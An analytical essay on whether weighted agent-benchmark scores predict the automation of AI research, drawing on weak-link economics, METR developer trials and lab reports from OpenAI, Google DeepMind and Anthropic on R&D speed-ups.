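The gap between OpenAI's success rates for monitoring training runs (79%) and writing inference code (25%) shows how one activity can hold back another. Suppose every new model needs 500 hours of each, and a lab has enough specialists in each to produce one model a quarter. If the success rates also apply to hours, the agent covers 52% of the labour, and each model still needs 105 human hours of monitoring and 375 of coding.

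If the specialists can't do one another's jobs, the coders can finish 1.33 models a quarter and the monitoring staff can handle 4.8. Coding therefore limits the lab's output, which rises by a third even though the agent covers more than half the labour. If the agent could do all the monitoring, the score would rise to 62.5% but output would stay the same. With the current agent, the lab could produce 2.1 models a quarter if people could switch jobs freely.

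The 2.1 is the harmonic mean of 4.8 and 1.33. It is lower than their ordinary average of 3.0 because a harmonic mean gives more weight to the smaller number. Benjamin Jones notes that Amdahl's law is a weighted harmonic mean, while benchmarks usually report an ordinary average of results. An ordinary average is fine for an exam but less suitable for building a rocket, where a single failure can waste the rest of the work.

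### Weak links

Economists call such activities weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the standard example, the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. It also quotes the economist Charles Jones, who observes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive.

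Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of spending. With σ for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and the other tasks held fixed,

gain in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Benjamin Jones's model also lets a lab move the money it saves to the remaining tasks, which changes the exponent to 1/(1 − σ). For a share of one third, the two versions give:

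| Elasticity σ | Other tasks held fixed | Savings moved to other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 3.38 | 5.06 |

The top right figure is Amdahl's limit. The other figures show how much the result depends on σ, which is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. As evidence that σ is below 1, they point out that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power grew enormously. Benjamin Jones uses 0.5, based on a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study compared teams that differed in their people, not their machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI.

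Benjamin Jones calculates how much infinitely good AI could speed up research, assuming that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and that machines initially account for a third of spending. If AI took over a quarter of the tasks people do now, research could go at most four times faster. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over roughly half of those tasks, and taking over 90% would raise the limit to 225 times. The share of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them, which is a good reason to measure that share carefully.

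### How soon will the last tasks go?

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of AI as a continuation of past automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their earlier trend. Growth becomes explosive only if machines take over the last weak links. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. For example, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

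Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement over AI and growth to weak links. People who expect faster gains can accept the formulas and still think the last tasks will be automated sooner. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The difference comes mainly from earlier automation.

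AI research could be among the first kinds of work to be fully automated. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the work is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and takes place in companies with unmatched data on their own workflows. The paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028, though it notes that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

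Full automation may not be necessary for very rapid progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes a case in which people always keep some research tasks, but their share keeps shrinking as AI improves. Trammell thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, despite the limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

The economists' case is stronger for the whole economy than for AI research. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a building, and an AI lab has few tasks like those. Benjamin Jones makes a similar exception for software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking. But AI research also needs experiments, and nobody has settled how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

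### Which weight for which question?

Hours are the right weight for estimating how much of today's labour an agent could replace, once we subtract the time people spend helping it. Cost shares are better for estimating how much a small improvement would add to a lab's output.

Neither weight measures how close a lab is to running without people. Suppose deciding which training run to scale up takes 1% of the hours and 1% of the budget. An agent that can do everything else scores 99% with either weight, but no large run starts until a person makes that decision. An agent that succeeds at 95% of every kind of work, including that decision, scores lower but might need people less, if it can detect its own failures and try again. To track progress towards full automation, a lab should report the agent's success rate on each essential activity and watch the activities with the lowest rates, even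 if they take only a few minutes a week.

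## Have weighted scores matched what happened inside AI labs?

If an agent scores 37% when tasks are weighted by engineer hours, a lab that uses it well should be able to free roughly that share of its engineers' time. By late 2026 there was enough data to start checking such predictions, but most of what labs publish measures how active their agents are or how fast their models improve, rather than hours freed.

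### METR's developer trials

The cleanest measurements come from outside the labs. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

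Tasks took about 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

A task score from the time would have suggested a saving. OpenAI's o3 had the longest horizon in METR's early estimates, at 110 minutes. On a curve of typical steepness, it would succeed on 63% of one-hour tasks. But METR's scale uses newcomers' times. If the gap between newcomers and maintainers on METR's own code held here, an hour of these developers' work would be a task of 5 to 18 hours on that scale, and o3 would succeed on only 12% to 30% of such tasks. At that rate, checking and redoing the AI's work could easily take longer than the successes save. (The comparison is loose, because the developers worked alongside the AI instead of handing over whole tasks.)

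METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the resulting data an unreliable signal. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the result as a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. It adds that METR considers this too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

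Developers' choice of tasks can bias a trial in the same way. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. Across all ten, the speed-up is 1.33 (10 hours against 7.5). If the developer dreads doing the five that AI speeds up by hand, and brings only one of them to the trial along with the other five tasks, the measured speed-up is 1.09 (6 hours against 5.5). A benchmark made from tickets that engineers volunteer has the same weakness.

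These trials measure time saved per task, which is close to what a score weighted by hours should predict. But they cover open-source projects, and no lab has published a similar trial on its own research.

### OpenAI: agent time, experiments and steering

In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent time for each day of human labour, a ratio that measures activity. Until June, its agents' total running time had been lower than its staff's working time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day and notes that it includes subagents, which are helpers launched by an agent. If an agent runs ten subagents on a search for an hour, the total rises by at least ten hours, however little the search was worth.

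A weighted score could not have predicted the 3.1 figure, because it doesn't measure how long the agent takes. An agent that learned to do the same tasks in half the time would get the same score.

The record number of experiments per researcher is also a measure of activity, though it is closer to research progress. A score weighted by engineer hours might predict that researchers would have time for more experiments, but not whether they would have the chips to run them. If the number of experiments grew only as fast as OpenAI's supply of chips, the agents might have contributed nothing, or researchers might have been unable to use the extra chips without them.

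OpenAI's finding that people intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks comes closest to measuring how much work agents took over. Suppose agents finish 60 of 100 such tasks, 35 of them with help. A benchmark that allows no human help would score the agents at about 25%, while a count of finished tasks would give 60%. The share of hours freed probably lies between the two, depending on how long the help took.

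Another source of error in the success rates is that OpenAI used an agent to classify the outcomes and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were unclear, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

### Google DeepMind: most of the code, no speed-up

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

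The other 12% of changes needed no human. That share is in effect an equal-weight score for coding work taken over, since each change counts once. Weighting by hours could make the score much smaller. If each of those changes would have taken an hour by hand, and each of the rest five hours, the share by hours would be under 3%. With so little work taken over, one would expect a roughly steady pace of progress. The share of code that AI wrote would have been a much worse guide to that pace.

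In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors.

AI can account for a large share of a lab's progress even if the pace of progress hasn't changed. Suppose the lab's index used to rise by ten points a year, and that without AI it would now rise by only six because the easy improvements are gone. If AI adds the other four points, it accounts for 40% of the year's progress, but the index still rises by ten. The article also credits AI with a faster launch schedule, but a lab can release models more often by making each improvement smaller.

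### Anthropic: eight times the code, twice the pace

Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Even if all that code is useful, research output may not have grown as much, because research also needs other work. Suppose coding and other work matter equally, and output is the square root of their product. If the other work stays the same, eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output, or twice the output if half of that code is padding.

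Outside the labs, the extra code may have produced even less. In a study of more than 700 software firms, described in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), coding agents greatly increased the amount of code developers wrote but not the amount of software their companies shipped.

METR's assessment at Anthropic measured the speed of progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data. The public part relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these estimates of the pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025:

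| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

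Adding the latest internal models to the public ones raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. It also makes it harder to believe that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz notes that someone could argue this from the public models alone.

This is a speed-up in benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, so it is not well suited to judging other task scores. If a lab trains its models more on problems like those in the tests, both the index and a weighted benchmark could rise even if the models can do no more of the lab's work.

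### The forecast that missed

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Simple arithmetic gives much the same answer:

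1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The 1.7 is therefore METR's measurement combined with METR's guess, and the evidence for the guess is mostly redacted. It isn't a second measurement.

Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model-based forecast, the forecasters had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November at under 4%. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

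This is a loose test of whether task scores can predict what happens in a lab, because Lifland and colleagues set the forecasting model using METR's time horizon, along with AI company revenue and how much AI speeds up coders. If METR's estimate is right, the model's forecast was far too cautious. But the time horizon may not have caused the error, since the model also had to estimate how much better coding would speed up research, and the forecasters could not tell which part was wrong. They had already complained that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need before a lab would rather lose its programmers than its AI.

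A score weighted by hours would remove some of that uncertainty, because 100% has an obvious meaning. But it would still be unclear how hours of work translate into progress.

### How much labour does a doubling require?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

AI progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. If training compute is growing at the same rate as before, any acceleration has to come from better algorithms. If algorithms used to account for between half and two-thirds of progress, they now have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

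Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to produce 2 to 3 times as much.

New ideas also get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to around 10, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

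If AI sped up research only by taking work away from people, a fourfold speed-up would require removing 75% of researchers' hours, and a tenfold speed-up would require removing 90%. According to Anthropic's own index, which reportedly weights tasks by human working time, Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. Even if that work took people no time and nothing else changed, researchers would be only 1.35 times as fast.

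The index uses tasks from July and METR's visit ended in late October, but this small difference in dates probably doesn't explain much of the gap. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A better explanation is that AI can speed up work that people still lead. A researcher who gets a chart in one minute instead of an hour still leads the analysis but finishes it sooner. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI cannot yet, entirely by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. So Anthropic's progress may have doubled while people still led the most important work. A benchmark of tasks that agents do alone doesn't measure this kind of help.

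The required speed-up may also be smaller than 10. If researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing experiments that need less computing power, extra labour speeds up research more than Cotra's square-root rule implies. The match with the staff's figure of 12 is weak support, because people judge their own speed badly, as the developers in METR's first trial did. In Anthropic's surveys, the reported speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report was little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

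Either way, a prediction of Anthropic's speed-up based on the 26% would have been too low. The doubling is also evidence against the idea that weak links keep AI's effect on research small, at least so far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

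### Do benchmarks cover the right work?

A score can also fail to predict what happens in a lab because the benchmark leaves out much of the work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* examines this for the whole US economy. The researchers sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks and had GPT-5 match each one to the occupations and work activities in O\*NET. Two people checked 90 of the matches at random and agreed with the model about 90% of the time. The researchers then compared the benchmarks with employment and total pay.

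Computing and mathematics jobs make up 7.6% of US employment but attract most of the benchmark effort. Several other fields are largely digital and hardly appear:

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The researchers blame convenience, since benchmark builders prefer work that is easy to describe and check automatically.

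Weighting can only partly correct for a benchmark that has too few tasks of one kind. Suppose 14 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks involve management, which should carry 15% of the weight. Weighting them that way makes the score only as precise as one from about 430 equally weighted tasks. If all 14 tasks are about scheduling meetings, the score still doesn't measure any other management work.

US employment is the wrong comparison for AI development, where a strong emphasis on programming is much less of a fault. A lab could match benchmark tasks to Epoch AI's list of research work and compare them with its own staff's hours, but it would need actual records of those hours. The US study instead estimates how much each skill matters from O\*NET's importance ratings, which its researchers warn do not show how many people use a skill in their daily work. The largest gaps would probably be in deciding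 what to work on and communicating results, because few of these tasks have an answer that a program can check.

### Has anyone tested the weights against each other?

None of these trials, lab reports or forecasts scores the same AI development items three ways (weighted equally, by engineer hours and by economic value) and then compares the scores with an observed outcome. So far, the argument for weighting items by hours instead of counting them equally is based only on arithmetic.

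Following one lab over time would be a poor test because all three scores rise as models improve, and so do the amount of code, the number of experiments and spending on agents. Almost any of these measures would appear to predict the others.

Comparing teams with different work would reveal more. Suppose an agent solves 80% of one-hour items and 20% of 20-hour items. Two teams each have 100 hours of work. Team A has 80 short items and one long one, and team B has 20 short items and four long ones. For the value weights, assume that an hour of work on a long item is worth twice as much as an hour on a short one:

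| | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 79% | 70% |
| Weighted by hours | 68% | 32% |
| Weighted by value | 60% | 27% |

If the agent then freed 45 hours for team A and 20 for team B, all three scores would be too high, but weighting by hours would have correctly predicted that team A saves about twice as much time as team B. With equal weights, the predicted savings would have been almost the same for both teams.

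This example could not show whether weighting by hours or by value is more accurate, because both sets of weights give nearly the same predicted ratio. To compare them, a lab would need teams whose hours differ greatly in value, such as one that repairs stalled training runs and one that builds internal dashboards. It would also need to measure a second outcome, such as money saved or delay avoided, because hours freed don't show whether the value weights are accurate.

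To measure the hours freed, the lab could assign tickets at random, as METR did, and record all the time people spend on them, including steering and review. Few engineers would now agree to work without AI, so the lab could compare an older agent with a newer one instead. It could then check which set of weights most closely predicted how many more hours the newer agent freed.
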